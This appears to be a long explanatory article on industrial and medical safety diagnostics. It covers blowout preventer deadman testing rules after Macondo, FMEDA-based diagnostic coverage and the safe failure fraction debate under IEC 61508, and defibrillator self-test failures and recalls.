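After the accident, the regulator made a deadman system compulsory on such rigs and required crews to test it on deck and again after first installing the blowout preventer on the well. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore regulator from 2011, issued a broader rule in 2016 and revised it in 2019 and 2023. When it announced the 2023 version, BSEE said the 2019 revision had weakened certain safety provisions.

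The equipment rules in force in August 2026 appear in the official online code, under eCFR's *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?* (BOP stands for blowout preventer). Several of them address what went wrong at Macondo:

- The preventer must have two shear rams, and the deadman must close both in sequence.
- It must be able to bring the whole pipe within reach of the blades, a requirement since May 2023.
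- If the pods' electronic modules contain batteries, the crew must be able to monitor their charge from the rig.

The eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?* requires crews to test the deadman on deck, separately from the emergency disconnect. They must test it again on the seabed, holding a pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch for five minutes to confirm that the blind shear ram has closed. In routine tests, they must alternate between control stations so that each station operates both pods.

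Changes in 2026 have mostly concerned other matters. In June, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated the industry standards that the rules cite, most of them about measuring oil and gas. A February proposal under the same main title would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start analysing a failed part of a blowout preventer and would drop some duplicate reports, but would not change the testing rules. BSEE expects the proposal to do no harm to safety and to save the whole industry about $43,000 a year. In July the Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus, which Democrats and environmentalists say reverses a key reform made after the accident (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

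In 2014 the Chemical Safety Board warned that a preventer with the same wiring faults could still pass the deadman tests introduced after the accident, because one working pod would be enough. It found that the fourth edition of API Standard 53, the industry standard for blowout preventers, did not require separate tests of the four computers either. The federal testing rules still do not explicitly require a separate deadman test of each pod. They do require operators to follow API Standard 53, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists the 2018 edition under the June rule.

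Battery monitoring can detect only some of these faults. A charge reading for the 27-volt battery would probably have revealed the blue pod's fault. In the yellow pod, monitoring might have prompted the crew to replace the weak 9-volt battery, but both coils would then have had power, and the opposed wiring would have stopped the pod from closing the ram.

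## How a certified device earns its diagnostic coverage figure

Buyers usually judge a safety device's self-tests by a single number, its diagnostic coverage. For the Rosemount 2051, a pressure transmitter that plants use for both ordinary control and safety trips, that number is 93%. It follows from failure rates that Chalupa (2024), of the consultancy exida, calculated for the manufacturer in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*.

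The 2051 reports pressure to the trip's controller as an electric current, normally between 4 and 20 milliamps. When its self-tests find a fault, the transmitter sends a current outside that range, either below 3.75 or above 21.75 milliamps, depending on which the user has chosen.

### From parts list to percentage

Chalupa used an FMEDA, the part-by-part analysis that can also supply proof test coverage. Engineers now at exida began developing the method in 1988, according to exida's *FMEDA Development*. It has five steps:

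1. The analyst lists every part that the safety function needs and looks up its failure rate.
2. The analyst divides that rate among the ways the part can fail. A connection can break, for example, or a memory chip can return wrong data.
3. The analyst judges what each failure does to the output. On the 2051, an error counts as a failure if it exceeds 2% of the measuring span. It is dangerous if the reading moves away from the trip point and safe if it moves towards it.
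4. For each dangerous failure, the analyst names the self-test that would find it and decides what share of cases the test would catch.
5. The analyst adds up the detected and undetected rates.

Chalupa gives only the totals for the 2051. The rows below are illustrative and describe a much simpler transmitter, with all rates in FIT:

| Part | How it fails | Rate | Effect | Self-test and credit | Detected | Undetected |
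|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Connection breaks | 40 | Dangerous | Range check, 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Sensor | Drifts away from trip point | 20 | Dangerous | None | 0 | 20 |
| Sensor | Drifts towards trip point | 20 | Safe | | | |
| Memory | Returns wrong data | 100 | Dangerous | Checksum, 99% | 99 | 1 |
| Processor | Stops | 50 | Dangerous | Watchdog timer, 90% | 45 | 5 |
| Output circuit | Current sticks | 30 | Dangerous | Read-back, 90% | 27 | 3 |
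| All dangerous failures | | 240 | | | 207 | 33 |

A checksum is a number computed from stored data, which changes if the data change. A watchdog timer resets the processor unless the processor keeps restarting it. The totals give the diagnostic coverage:

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU) = 207 / (207 + 33) = 86%

λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect. Most of the undetected rate comes from the drifting sensor, because the electronics do not flag a reading that is wrong but plausible.

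According to *Know Your Safety Application Notes*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, a part's manufacturer usually supplies its failure rate and the split between its failure modes. The diagnostic coverage credited to each self-test is more often a matter of judgement. IEC 61508 lists common self-tests and normally caps the coverage an analyst may claim for each at 60%, 90% or 99%.

For the version of the 2051 that measures differential or gauge pressure, Chalupa's totals are:

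| Type of failure | Rate (FIT) |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, found by the transmitter's own tests | 371 |
| Dangerous, current too high, found by the controller | 14 |
| Dangerous, current too low, found by the controller | 85 |
| Dangerous undetected | 35 |
| Safe | 52 |
| No effect on the output | 191 |
| Unnoticed loss of a self-test | 14 |

The first three rows add up to 470 FIT, so DC is 470 / 505, or 93%. About a fifth of the detected rate depends on the controller detecting an out-of-range current.

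With a perfect proof test every year, the 35 undetected FIT give a PFDavg of 0.00015. Without any diagnostics, all 505 FIT would stay hidden until the proof test and the PFDavg would be 0.0022, 14 times higher.

Chalupa credits a simple proof test of the output current with 43% coverage, and one that also checks calibration at two pressures with 81%. If technicians simulate the pressure electrically, the calibration check can't reveal sensor failures. The lever test at Buncefield had the same weakness.

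### What the credit buys

A high coverage figure lowers the calculated PFDavg. It can also spare the buyer a second device. IEC 61508 limits the SIL that a device may claim according to its safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

λS is the rate of safe failures. For the 2051, SFF is 522 / 557, or 94%. ISO 13849, the machinery standard, divides diagnostic coverage into bands at the same percentages. The SIL limits below apply to complex devices, meaning those with a microprocessor or similar electronics:

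| Percentage | Coverage band in ISO 13849 (DC) | Highest SIL for one device (SFF) | Highest SIL for two, either of which can act (SFF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | None | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | Low | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | Medium | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | High | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

At 94%, a single 2051 can serve in a SIL 2 trip. Simple devices, such as many valves, can qualify alone for SIL 2 from 60% and for SIL 3 from 90%. A device must meet both this limit and the PFDavg requirement. ISO 13849 combines the coverage band with the layout of the control system and the average time to a dangerous failure.

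ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has two such percentages. The single-point fault metric measures how well a design avoids or detects faults that could cause harm on their own. The latent-fault metric covers faults that cause harm only in combination with another, such as a dead self-test. It measures how many of them are safe, detected by a test or noticed by the driver. The targets rise with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL):

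| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | 90% | 60% |
| ASIL C | 97% | 80% |
| ASIL D | 99% | 90% |

### Fast enough, and followed by action

Diagnostics help only if they find a fault before the next demand. Chalupa assumes that the 2051 detects its internal faults within an hour, which is easily fast enough for a trip with one demand in ten years. For frequent demands, the dangerous failure rate is 35 FIT if the demands are more than ten hours apart, and 505 FIT if they are closer together, since the diagnostics are then not credited.

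The lower rate looks optimistic for demands only slightly more than ten hours apart. If detection takes an hour, up to a tenth of the detectable faults, or 47 of 470 FIT, would still be hidden when the next demand came. That is more than the rate of faults the diagnostics can't detect at all. IEC 61508 is stricter about a single device that faces frequent demands. The device's diagnostic tests must run at least 100 times as often as demands occur, unless the device can find a fault and stop the machine before any harm occurs.

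The controller must also act on the fault signal. Suppose an engineer installs the 2051 in a high-pressure trip, sets its fault signal to the low end, and forgets to program the controller to recognise out-of-range currents. The controller then reads every fault signal as a very low pressure and does nothing. The 371 FIT of failures that the transmitter detects and the 85 FIT that drive the current low become undetected. Together with the original 35 FIT, they bring the undetected total to 491 FIT, and the PFDavg rises to 0.0022, almost what it would be without diagnostics.

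If the controller only raises an alarm and the plant keeps running, detected failures add to the PFDavg until the transmitter is repaired. They add only 0.00002 if it is back in service within 48 hours on average, but more than undetected failures do if repairs take more than about two weeks.

In *IEC 61508 Product Approvals*, a critique of product certification, Summers objects that nearly every analysis report assumes an operator will take over as soon as the alarm sounds. Many plants install automatic trips because operators can't respond quickly or reliably enough. The risk assessment may also have already counted the operator as a separate safeguard. The safe failure fraction (SFF) doesn't reflect either problem, because a fault that only raises an alarm counts the same as one that shuts down the plant.

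### The dispute over safe failure fraction

Critics also object that SFF can be higher for the less reliable of two devices. Suppose neither device has any safe failures. In the first, diagnostics detect 900 FIT of dangerous failures and miss 100, so its SFF is 90% and it may be used alone at SIL 2. In the second, they detect 50 FIT and miss 50, so its SFF is 50%. If the second is a complex device, it may not be used alone at any SIL, although its rate of undetected dangerous failures is half that of the first.

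A designer can raise the SFF by choosing a less reliable part. If the memory in the illustrative transmitter failed ten times as often, with the same checksum, the SFF would rise from 87% to 96% and the limit from SIL 1 to SIL 2, but the undetected failure rate would also rise, from 33 to 42 FIT. *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a post on Analog Devices' engineering blog, describes a similar case, in which memory errors can be so common and so easy to detect that they outweigh everything else in the calculation.

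The post also compares a well-made device with 50 FIT of dangerous failures and no diagnostics with a cheap one that has 5,000 FIT and 99% coverage. Both have 50 FIT undetected, which is low enough for SIL 3, but only the cheap one meets the SFF rule. In an informal LinkedIn poll, 58 voters split evenly between the two approaches. Seven of the ten voters from the responsible IEC working group preferred the well-made device.

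According to Summers, the committee wanted the rule to stop manufacturers from claiming a high SIL for a single device based on an optimistic calculation. Summers objects that SFF depends on the same doubtful data, but this is only partly true. If every failure rate is five times too low, PFDavg is also five times too low, but SFF doesn't change. SFF is wrong when the analyst leaves out failures that diagnostics can't detect.

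Chalupa's figures, for example, apply to clean service, where the impulse lines don't block. Users in other services must add their own rate for blockages. If that rate were 100 FIT and all the blockages went undetected, the same transmitter's coverage would fall from 93% to 78%.

The critics overlook that frequent detected failures also help a site check the manufacturer's predicted failure rate. A site with 25 of the cheap devices would get about one fault alarm a year, so it would soon notice if the true rate were much higher. The reliable device without diagnostics gives no such warning. Even so, λDU is the better basis for choosing between two devices. A minimum SFF makes more sense for new electronics, whose failure rates nobody has yet confirmed in use.

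Summers's most specific complaint is that analysts had been counting "no effect" failures as safe failures, although a device that still works hasn't failed. One valve had 8.2 real failures per thousand years and 9.4 with no effect. Its SFF was 80.9% with the no-effect failures included and 59.2% without them, just under the 60% that a simple device needs to be used alone at SIL 2.

Summers wrote before the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which closed this loophole. O'Reilly explains in *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* that only failures that force a safe state, such as a needless trip, now count as safe. Chalupa therefore leaves the 191 FIT of no-effect failures out of the 2051's score. Including all 205 FIT from the last two rows of the table would have raised the score only from 94% to 95%.

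The same edition introduced an alternative, Route 2H, which drops the SFF requirement if the system has enough redundancy and users have supplied enough data on failures. The original rule became Route 1H. Analog Devices considers the new route unsuitable for new electronic modules, which have no field history, and says the extra redundancy is a burden in robots, where space and weight matter.

The 2051 also qualifies by this route, for SIL 2 as a single device or SIL 3 in a redundant pair. IEC 61508 gives few details of how much data is enough, so exida set its own criteria, including 100 million operating hours for each component and an audit of how the data were collected. These criteria still fall short of what Summers wants, which is proof that the whole device has worked in a similar plant. A component can have a good record in other products and still fail because of how a new design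 uses it.

### Ways of checking a claim

Expert judgement is the cheapest way to estimate coverage and the hardest to check. Rosemount's own engineers analysed the main circuit board of the 2051, and exida reviewed their work. Summers complains that analysis reports usually give only totals and leave out the failure modes, so users can't work out which failures would be safe or dangerous in their own plant.

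Fault injection is more direct. Engineers break a part on purpose, or simulate the break, and see whether the diagnostics respond. exida does this for a sample of failures in each analysis. The only fault injection results that Chalupa lists for the 2051 are from November 2011, more than ten years before exida updated the analysis for the current main board. Those results may still be valid for the parts that haven't changed.

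A modern chip has too many possible faults to simulate them all. Armato, Kehl and Fischer (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics*, give the standard formula for the size of a random sample:

n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share, which engineers set to 0.5 to be cautious. For a million faults and a margin of one percentage point, about 9,500 simulations are enough. If the coverage is near 99%, the actual margin is about 0.2 points.

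The margin of error covers only the chance involved in sampling faults. If the program running on the simulated chip never uses a faulty circuit, the fault looks harmless, even though a different program might have exposed it. Simulating the chip gate by gate gives the most accurate results but takes so long that engineers often use a coarser model and correct the result by judgement.

Field data show how devices fail in real use, including in ways nobody thought to simulate. Experience with some defibrillators, for example, showed that a daily self-test could miss a faulty part. But exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014) explains why manufacturers' records of returned products are a poor source of failure rates. Manufacturers don't know how many failed devices customers send back or how long each was in use, and they often classify returns as "no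 problem found" or blame the customer. Companies' own databases can be much better, although differences in what counts as a failure change the rates by a factor of 2 to 20.

Return data probably also overstate diagnostic coverage, because a device that reports its own fault gets sent back, while one with a latent failure stays in place until a proof test or a demand. Proof test records, such as those of Norway's offshore operators, are a better source for λDU.

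Summers and exida disagree about how well predictions match experience. Summers cites industry guidance that manufacturers' theoretical figures for pressure transmitters were three to ten times better than plant owners' data. exida's analyses of several transmitter designs predicted an average of 502 FIT, compared with 496 FIT in records from the chemical company Dow and 420 FIT in an offshore database.

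The match with Dow is impressive, but it covers only the total failure rate. If two transmitters each had a total rate of 500 FIT, one could have 35 FIT undetected and the other 250, so the comparison doesn't test the coverage figures. exida also uses field data to calibrate its component rates, which makes some agreement likely, and it sells these analyses. Its evidence supports using FMEDA to predict how often a device will fail, but provides much weaker support for using it to predict how many of those failures will be hidden.

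### Error bars for coverage

Armato and colleagues, who work for the car parts maker Bosch, propose that analysts state how uncertain each input is and calculate the effect on the final percentage. They work with the single-point fault metric from ISO 26262:

SPFM = 1 − Σ (1 − DCᵢ) · λᵢ / λtot

The sum runs over all the failure modes, each with its own rate and coverage. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the standard error of the result is approximately

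σ ≈ (1 / λtot) · √( Σ λᵢ² · σ²(DCᵢ) + Σ (1 − DCᵢ)² · σ²(λᵢ) )

The first sum under the root comes from errors in coverage, which matter most for parts that fail often, and the second comes from errors in failure rates, which matter most where coverage is poor.

The formula also applies to the diagnostic coverage of the illustrative transmitter. Suppose the failure rates are exact, the credit for the checksum could be wrong by one percentage point, and the credits for the range check, watchdog and read-back could be wrong by five points each. The coverage is then 86%, give or take 1.5 points. The watchdog's credit accounts for almost half of the variance, so the watchdog is the first self-test to check by fault injection. Armato and colleagues call this kind of ranking an error importance identifier.

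Applied to part of a processor, the method gave a standard error of 0.53 percentage points, enough to put the design's compliance with the ASIL B target in doubt. A result just above a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a design meets it, and the same is true for the 60%, 90% and 99% limits in IEC 61508.

The method assumes that errors are independent, which the paper acknowledges is questionable because one self-test often covers several failure modes. If all four credits in the example transmitter were too high together, the error would be 2.9 points instead of 1.5. Someone must also estimate the uncertainty of each input. Where engineers haven't measured the coverage, they have to judge its uncertainty as well as its value.

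### When the diagnostics themselves fail

A self-test can fail without anyone noticing. The device still works, but dangerous failures that the self-test used to catch will now be latent. If all the diagnostics in the 2051 stopped working, its rate of undetected dangerous failures would rise from 35 to 505 FIT. In a device with 99% coverage, the same loss would raise the rate a hundredfold.

Random failures of the self-tests hardly matter in the 2051. Chalupa gives 14 FIT for the undetected loss of a self-test. Even if each such failure disabled all the diagnostics for the rest of a ten-year period, this would add less than 1% to the PFDavg, assuming a perfect yearly test of the transmitter itself. A misprogrammed controller is much more dangerous because it disables almost all the diagnostics from the first day. The proof tests Chalupa suggests can help find this error. Technicians command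 the transmitter to send its high and low fault currents, and could check at the same time that the controller responds. But these steps don't show whether the transmitter would detect a real fault.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about failures of the diagnostics themselves. According to Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, manufacturers must state the failure rate of the diagnostics, but the standard sets no minimum for how many of those failures must be safe or detected. Other standards go further. ISO 26262 has included a latent-fault metric since 2011, and the machinery standard IEC 62061 requires diagnostics either to be as reliable as the safety function they check or to be tested every two years.

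The third edition of IEC 61508 adds a clause on diagnostic functions. Analog Devices' *Are Your Diagnostics Really Part of the Safety Function?* describes two of its requirements. The protection against design errors in a diagnostic may be at most one level below that of the safety function. In many cases the diagnostic must also meet a target diagnostic safe failure fraction (DSFF).

Analog Devices' *Are Some Diagnostics Self-checking?* defines the DSFF as the safe share of the diagnostic's failures, and says the target will be 60% or 90% at most. Some diagnostics meet the target without any additions, such as a 16-bit checksum on a data link. If the circuit that calculates the checksum breaks, the system will almost certainly trip, because only one of 65,536 possible values is right. The circuit that compares the two checksums can fail dangerously by always reporting a match. If it is a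 tenth of the size of the first circuit and its failure rate is proportional to its size, the DSFF is 91% even when all its failures are counted as dangerous.

Diagnostic coverage is harder to justify for a watchdog timer, because a failed watchdog looks the same as a working one as long as the processor keeps restarting it in time.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a diagnostic. In a supply voltage monitor, the half that shuts the system down when the voltage is too high responds only to a fault, but the low-voltage half is needed in normal operation because the voltage is briefly too low every time the system starts. Analog Devices argues that the low-voltage half belongs to the safety function, and that its undetected failures count directly towards the PFDavg.

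Anton Alexeev, in Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), hopes the new clause will end the frequent arguments about "diagnostics of diagnostics" during certification. The clause won't settle the dispute over SFF, because the draft that IEC (2025) circulated for comment and voting keeps the tables that set the maximum SIL for simple and complex devices and the annex on calculating SFF.

Voting on the final draft of IEC 61508-2, the hardware part, closed on 13 November 2026. The project record gives no result and still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

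## Defibrillators whose daily self-test missed a faulty part

A public automated external defibrillator (AED) lets a bystander treat someone whose heart has stopped pumping. The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's rhythm through them. If a shock could help, the device charges a capacitor and releases the energy through the pads. Demands are rare. *Availability and use of public access defibrillators in Busan Metropolitan City*, a South Korean survey, reports 15 uses among 196 units, or one use per unit every 26.3 years. Each demand is also urgent, because the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation or a shock, according to Resuscitation Council UK.

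Owners can't test a defibrillator by shocking a healthy person, and few have the equipment to measure a shock, so they rely on the device's self-tests and a light that shows whether the latest one passed.

### What the self-tests exercise

The American manufacturer Cardiac Science describes the schedule for one of its models, the Powerheart G3, in *Rescue Ready® performance sets Powerheart AEDs apart*:

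| Interval | What the device tests |
|---|---|
| Every day | Battery, hardware, software and pads |
| Every week | A partial charge of the high-voltage electronics |
| Every month | A charge to full energy |

If a test fails, an indicator on the handle turns from green to red and the unit beeps. Other makers use different schedules. The HeartSine defibrillators described in Network Rail's *Maintenance FAQ* test themselves once a week. A Philips manual describes a daily test and a more detailed one, which takes about a minute and starts when someone removes and reinserts the battery. Philips advises against running the detailed test more often than necessary because it drains the battery.

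A full monthly charge shows that the capacitor can reach its working voltage. In a rescue, the pads must also stick to a chest and conduct through it, the electronics must read a weak signal from a patient who is being moved, and the unit may have to give several shocks in a row. Somebody also has to hear the spoken instructions.

When an industrial transmitter detects its own fault, the controller can shut down the plant. A defibrillator has no comparable safe state. It can only signal that it needs service, and it may be useless until somebody notices.

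### The Cardiac Science recalls

On 13 November 2009 Cardiac Science recalled Powerheart and CardioVive defibrillators made between August 2003 and August 2009. Courthouse News reported that the company had received 64 complaints about four resistors. Two involved a failure to deliver a shock. The company said the self-tests might not detect the fault.

The company promised a software update by May 2010. Until then, it told owners to follow the usual maintenance procedures and call if the indicator turned red. This was little help if a unit had a fault that the self-test couldn't detect, because the indicator would stay green.

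The recall grew on 27 April 2010, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its warning to about 280,000 units worldwide. According to DAIC's *FDA Warns Of Several Faulty External Defibrillators* (2010), these belonged to 14 models, including some sold under the Nihon Kohden and GE names. The faulty parts could prevent a shock. They could also interrupt the rhythm analysis, stop the device from recognising its pads, or add so much electrical noise that it couldn't read the heart, so a unit that charged normally could still fail to treat the patient.

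Cardiac Science had released the first update, for two Powerheart models, on 24 February, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA expands external defib recall to 280K devices*. The update was meant to widen the self-test, but the FDA reviewed the software and found that it detected only some of the defects. One possible reason is that software can check only what the existing circuits can measure. The company issued the remaining versions on 29 June and called the fault rare in *Software Update Now Available for Remaining AEDs Affected by November 2009 Recall*.

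A rough calculation supports that. If the 280,000 units had been in service for three years on average, and people used them as seldom as in Busan, there would have been about 32,000 uses. Two failures to shock would be a rate of one in 16,000. The true rate was probably higher, because many failures may go unreported. Fewer than one in ten people in the UK survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so a death after a failed shock doesn't seem unusual. But even if users had reported only a tenth of the failures, the rate would be about one in 1,600.

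The FDA advised hospitals, nursing homes and other high-risk settings to find substitutes and have the recalled defibrillators repaired or replaced. If no substitute was available, it recommended using the recalled units because they might still work.

Cardiac Science had also said that the resistor problem did not affect units made since August 2009. In February 2010 it recalled about 12,200 units because a different fault might prevent them from delivering a shock. It had made or serviced these units between October 2009 and January 2010. According to Safety+Health's *AED manufacturer issues product recall, software update*, the company's own quality checks had found the problem.

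Two years later, a hidden fault appeared in units made between July and December 2011. A component could fail during a rescue, and the self-test might not detect that it had failed or was about to fail, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Cardiac Science Corporation Recalls Automated External Defibrillators* (2012). This time the company asked customers to return the units to the factory, as reported in HealthExec's *Cardiac Science calls defibrillators home for corrections*.

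### A warning that a later test could erase

The self-test in defibrillators from Defibtech, another American manufacturer, could detect a low battery, but the next self-test could clear the finding. The owner might then see no warning, even though the battery could be too weak to deliver a shock. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ReviveR AEDDefibtech Sentry* (2007) covers 14,022 units and lists software design as the cause.

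The recall notice doesn't explain why the later test passed. A weak battery can recover some voltage at rest, as the investigators of the Deepwater Horizon accident found, so a test with a light load could well pass a day after one with a heavier load failed. If so, more frequent testing would be harmful, because it would give the device more chances to erase the warning. The obvious remedy is software that keeps the warning until somebody replaces the battery. Some machine guard doors lose a detected fault in a similar way.

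Defibtech recalled 65,885 more defibrillators in the United States in 2011. HealthDay's *FDA* reported that the defibrillators' software could cancel a shock while the device was charging.

### How often defibrillators fail in use

The most detailed analysis of failed rescues uses reports to the FDA. DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures*, reviewed every report from June 1993 to October 2008 in which the patient died. They found 1,150 failed attempts at defibrillation, including the following:

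| Problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Device failed to deliver a shock it had recommended | 524 |
| Device failed to complete its analysis of the rhythm | 252 |
| Operator disagreed with the analysis | 149 |
| Device switched off unexpectedly | 110 |
| Device announced a low battery | 54 |
| Device never switched on | 37 |

Nearly half of the attempts failed at the shock, the hardest step to test in advance. Very few devices were completely dead. DeLuca and colleagues conclude that the self-tests miss some conditions that can make a unit switch off during a rescue. When a unit failed, a backup often delivered the shock instead.

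The causes are less certain than the stages. Two reviewers who read each report independently agreed on the most likely cause only 55.9% of the time before a third reviewer intervened. Many reports were also incomplete and uncorroborated. The estimate in Cardiovascular Business' *Study* that battery and power problems caused a fifth of the failures is therefore approximate.

The analysis also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often people try to use a defibrillator. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *Portable defibrillators need regular maintenance to prevent failures* points out this gap. Pollock, an industry representative, told Occupational Health & Safety (2011) that the devices work more than 99.9% of the time, and that critics should compare the failures with the 1 to 2 million units distributed. But most of those units are never needed in an emergency, so the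 failures should be compared with the number of uses.

If one use in a thousand failed, 1,150 failures would imply 1.15 million uses. At the Busan rate of one use per device every 26 years, that would take about 30 million device-years. A separate study by Shah and Maisel, reported by Medical Device Daily, covered only 2.78 million device-years between 1996 and 2005. This suggests that Pollock's 99.9% was optimistic, especially as DeLuca and colleagues counted only cases in which the patient died. It doesn't refute the figure, because the failures and the device-years come from different periods, and police and ambulance crews use their defibrillators far more often than the Busan rate. Shah and Maisel also found that manufacturers recalled 21.2% of the units distributed during their study period, mostly for electrical or software problems.

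Recent FDA figures show that self-tests catch many faults. Manufacturers and users sent the FDA between 13,000 and 17,000 reports a year from 2021 to 2025. From 2021 through the first part of 2026, about 13,600 reports listed a self-test failure and about 3,400 listed a failure to deliver a shock. A report can list several problems, and the number of uses is again unknown.

### What inspectors find on the wall

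Inspections show the state of defibrillators between rescues. *Functionality of registered automated external defibrillators* (Jespersen, Kjoelbye and colleagues, 2022) reports on visits to every registered unit on the Danish island of Bornholm in 2019. *Trends in maintenance status and usability of public automated external defibrillators* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2022) analyses five years of inspections in Seoul. *Public access defibrillators* (Thomas-Lamotte, Benameur and colleagues, 2024) reports on a maintenance company's audit in France.

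| Survey | Inspections | Not ready or non-compliant | Expired or invalid pads | Failed self-test or malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jespersen and colleagues | 221 | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| Kim and colleagues | 23,619 | 15% | 13% | 3% |
| Thomas-Lamotte and colleagues | 6,021 | 59% | 32%, including expired batteries | Not given |

The French figure is so high partly because the auditors also counted poor storage and open recalls. They found 228 defibrillators and 472 sets of pads still in place despite a safety recall. The maintenance company employed one of the letter's authors and had a commercial interest in the result. The letter also does not establish whether the non-compliant units would have worked, since pads a month past their expiry date, for example, may still conduct.

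These surveys mainly measure neglect, and none measures the kind of fault found in Cardiac Science's defibrillators. On Bornholm, 21% of the units registered by 2010 were not functional, compared with 6% of those registered from 2016. A unit counted as functional if it was accessible, its pads were in date and it passed its self-test, so one with a bad resistor and a green light would have counted too.

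An American study went further and tested units in several phases. Dubinsky (2017), in *One in five AEDs in four regions failed at least one phase*, quotes the lead researcher, Brad Sutton, who blamed the lack of national maintenance standards. The one-in-five figure does not show how many of the failing units would have been unable to deliver a shock.

### What a ready light does to human checking

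According to a Philips manual, owners need not start the detailed self-test as long as the green light is blinking. This is sensible for the battery, but it means that the owner's check is no longer independent of the device's. Resuscitation Council UK asks volunteers to confirm that the pads are sealed and in date and that the status indicator shows "OK". Checking the pads adds information, but for the electronics the volunteer only reads the result of the self-test, so the check has zero proof test coverage for any fault the self-test missed. The operators at Browns Ferry were in the same position when they relied on lights that followed the valve's stem.

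Checking the light is still worthwhile because many warnings go unnoticed. Eight of the 221 units on Bornholm had failed their self-tests, and nobody had dealt with them. In 2011 Cardiac Science said two self-test errors had recurred in its Powerheart G3 units over the previous six years. Both errors put the unit into a "service required" state, so the diagnostics had worked. The company reminded owners to check the indicator every day, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Powerheart AED, G3, CardioVive AED, GE Responder AED* (2011), which covers 195,739 units in the United States.

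Daily checks are a lot to ask of a volunteer who may never see the device used. *Optimising the emergency-readiness of public access defibrillators across Wales* (Goodfellow, Hardyman and colleagues, 2026) found that units stayed out of service for a week or more mainly because they had no assigned guardian or the guardian didn't answer alerts. Some alerts had gone to junk mail folders. After the government paid for six regional coordinators, the share of registered units listed as ready rose from 89% to 94% between August 2022 and July 2024. There was no comparison group, and the figures come from a national register, which can't show whether a unit listed as ready would deliver a shock. The coordinators also visited sites, and in five months they returned 107 units to service after use.

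### Stricter approval and the HeartSine recalls

Before the FDA tightened its rules in January 2015, manufacturers could sell a new defibrillator by showing that it was similar to one already on the market. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) requires a full application for each system, including the pads and batteries. The agency has since approved the Powerheart G3 and its successor, the G5. The agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes the same pattern of daily, weekly and monthly self-tests.

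Approval can expose a weak design, but production faults can still enter later. HeartSine, a Belfast manufacturer owned by the American company Stryker, has had several. In April 2024 Stryker told customers that a manufacturing fault could silence the voice prompts. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HeartSine* (2024) lists 183,248 units and attributes the fault to process control. HeartSine's *Power Cycle Instructions* (2024) state that the fault triggers no warning message, and ask owners to switch the unit on every three months and listen for the prompts.

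This is a proof test, added because the diagnostics could not detect the failure. If the speaker fails at a constant rate and is checked every three months, a failure goes undetected for about six weeks on average. Without the check, a unit that nobody switches on for ten years would be about 40 times as likely to be silent, on average over that time. But HeartSine's *Field Safety Notices* (2026) disclosed that some units delivered between March 2024 and February 2025 came without the sheet that describes the check.

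In June 2025 Stryker recalled HeartSine defibrillators with a faulty circuit board component. Switching the unit on and listening would not reveal the fault. The component could fail while the device was holding its charge, during a shock or afterwards, and the unit would then stop working. According to HPRA's *HeartSine Samaritan® PAD (Public Access Defibrillator) 350P 360P 450P 500P* (2025), a notice from the Irish regulator, most units would deliver two shocks before failing. Quality testing had revealed the fault, and no failure had been reported on a patient. Stryker considered failure unlikely and told owners without an alternative to keep their units in service.

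Owners can also disable a HeartSine defibrillator during maintenance by incorrectly inserting the pack that contains its battery and pads. In October 2025, HeartSine warned that this mistake had occurred, that it was not always obvious, and that it could stop the unit from switching on (*Field Safety Notices*, 2025).

In July, Stryker's *Updated HeartSine Field Action* (2026) added an intermittent fault in another internal part to the field action. Stryker expected to supply all replacements by 31 May 2027. Health Canada listed a Type I recall, its most serious class, for three HeartSine models on 25 November 2026, according to Recall Atlas' *HeartSine® Samaritan® PAD 350P/360P/500P* (2026).

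### Remote monitoring

Some newer defibrillators send their self-test results to the owner or manufacturer over a wireless network. Avive's *AED Maintenance Requirements* describes alerts sent when a unit fails a self-test, gets too hot or cold, or goes missing. Avive can also update the software remotely. Remote updates could have spared Cardiac Science's customers months of updating units one by one in 2010, although the new software would still have missed some of the defects.

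In the Bornholm survey, 29 of the 40 units that were not functional had failed a self-test, had expired pads or were missing from their registered location. A monitoring system that tracked all three could have flagged them. The other 11 were behind locked doors or other obstacles, or in cabinets that wouldn't open, and somebody has to discover these problems in person. ECRI, an American organisation that evaluates medical equipment, recommends that health care facilities inspect each unit at least monthly, even if it has Wi-Fi. It notes in TechNation that the connection can raise the price and shorten the battery's life.

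Monitoring reports the self-test result sooner but doesn't improve the test. A unit with an undetected resistor fault would still report every day that it was ready. Pooled results could help indirectly, since a manufacturer that saw the same error code across thousands of units might not need six years to act on it. For faults that produce no code, the manufacturer could repeatedly discharge a random sample of installed units into a test load. If 3,000 units all passed, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 had a fault that the test could reveal.

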